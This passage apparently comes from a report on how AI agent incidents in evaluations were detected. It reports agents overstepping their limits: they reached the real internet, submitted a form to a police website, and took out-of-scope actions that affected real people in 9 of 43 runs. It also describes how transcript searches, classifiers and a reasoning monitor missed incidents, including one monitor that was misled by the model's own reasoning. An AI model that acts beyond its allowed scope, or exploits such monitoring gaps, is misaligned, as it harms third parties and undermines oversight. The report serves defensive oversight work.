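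Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing a local television station, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28. If so, the tip was in the logs for 72 days before anyone noticed it, and the police learned of it nine days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it might never have found the tip.

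The police website's spam filter limited the harm, but Anthropic did not control it. A rule that stopped the agent before it submitted any form on a live site would have been a better safeguard, as would a monitor that flagged the submission the same day. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

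### Automated review of transcripts

No team of people could have read all of Anthropic's test logs, so software has to do most of the searching, and it can miss incidents. When Anthropic searched for cybersecurity incidents, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, it came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January.

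Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The first scan failed because the set it searched didn't include the missing transcripts, so a better reviewing model wouldn't have helped. A company needs a complete list of its agents' sessions, made independently of the search, to check that every session has a transcript and that the search covered it. It could compare that list with the number of model calls on its bill.

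The wider search also depended on Anthropic's instructions about what to look for. It was complete by September 9, almost three weeks before the police tip became known. Even if the search covered that run, a reviewer looking for break-ins could have passed over a form submission.

Searches this large also produce false alarms. Even if the second stage wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have to read about 9,200 of the 9.2 million transcripts to find the seven runs that contained the four incidents. A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more real cases.

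Anthropic also tested whether several automatic checks would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The misuse classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would have blocked two. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, since a check that catches only 37% of such incidents would still catch all three about one time in twenty. Anthropic's larger test of the auto-mode classifier, which found a 17% miss rate, is better evidence.

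A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated and that the model was therefore doing no real harm. Auto mode's classifier receives the tool calls without the agent's explanations, partly to prevent this. It is probably best to run both checks separately, because reasoning sometimes reveals a plan before the agent acts on it, and the record of actions doesn't depend on how the agent explains them.

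Automated review is better at flagging a run than at explaining it. The best general model that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in about a quarter of software-engineering runs. Anthropic relied heavily on models to classify passages in its September assessment and acknowledges that people couldn't check every classification. Anthropic trusts comparisons between two versions of an experiment, such as the edited and unedited PyPI transcripts, more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both versions.

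Reviewing many runs of the same task helps an auditor tell a rare lapse from a frequent one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. An auditor who reviewed only one run could have missed this behaviour, because the other 34 runs contained no such action.

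A review can also happen early enough to prevent the damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A developer could use a much simpler automatic check on the migrations folder, which looks for changes after each command and pauses the agent if it finds any. The bad edit would still happen, but the developer would learn of it within seconds and could undo it before the migration ran.
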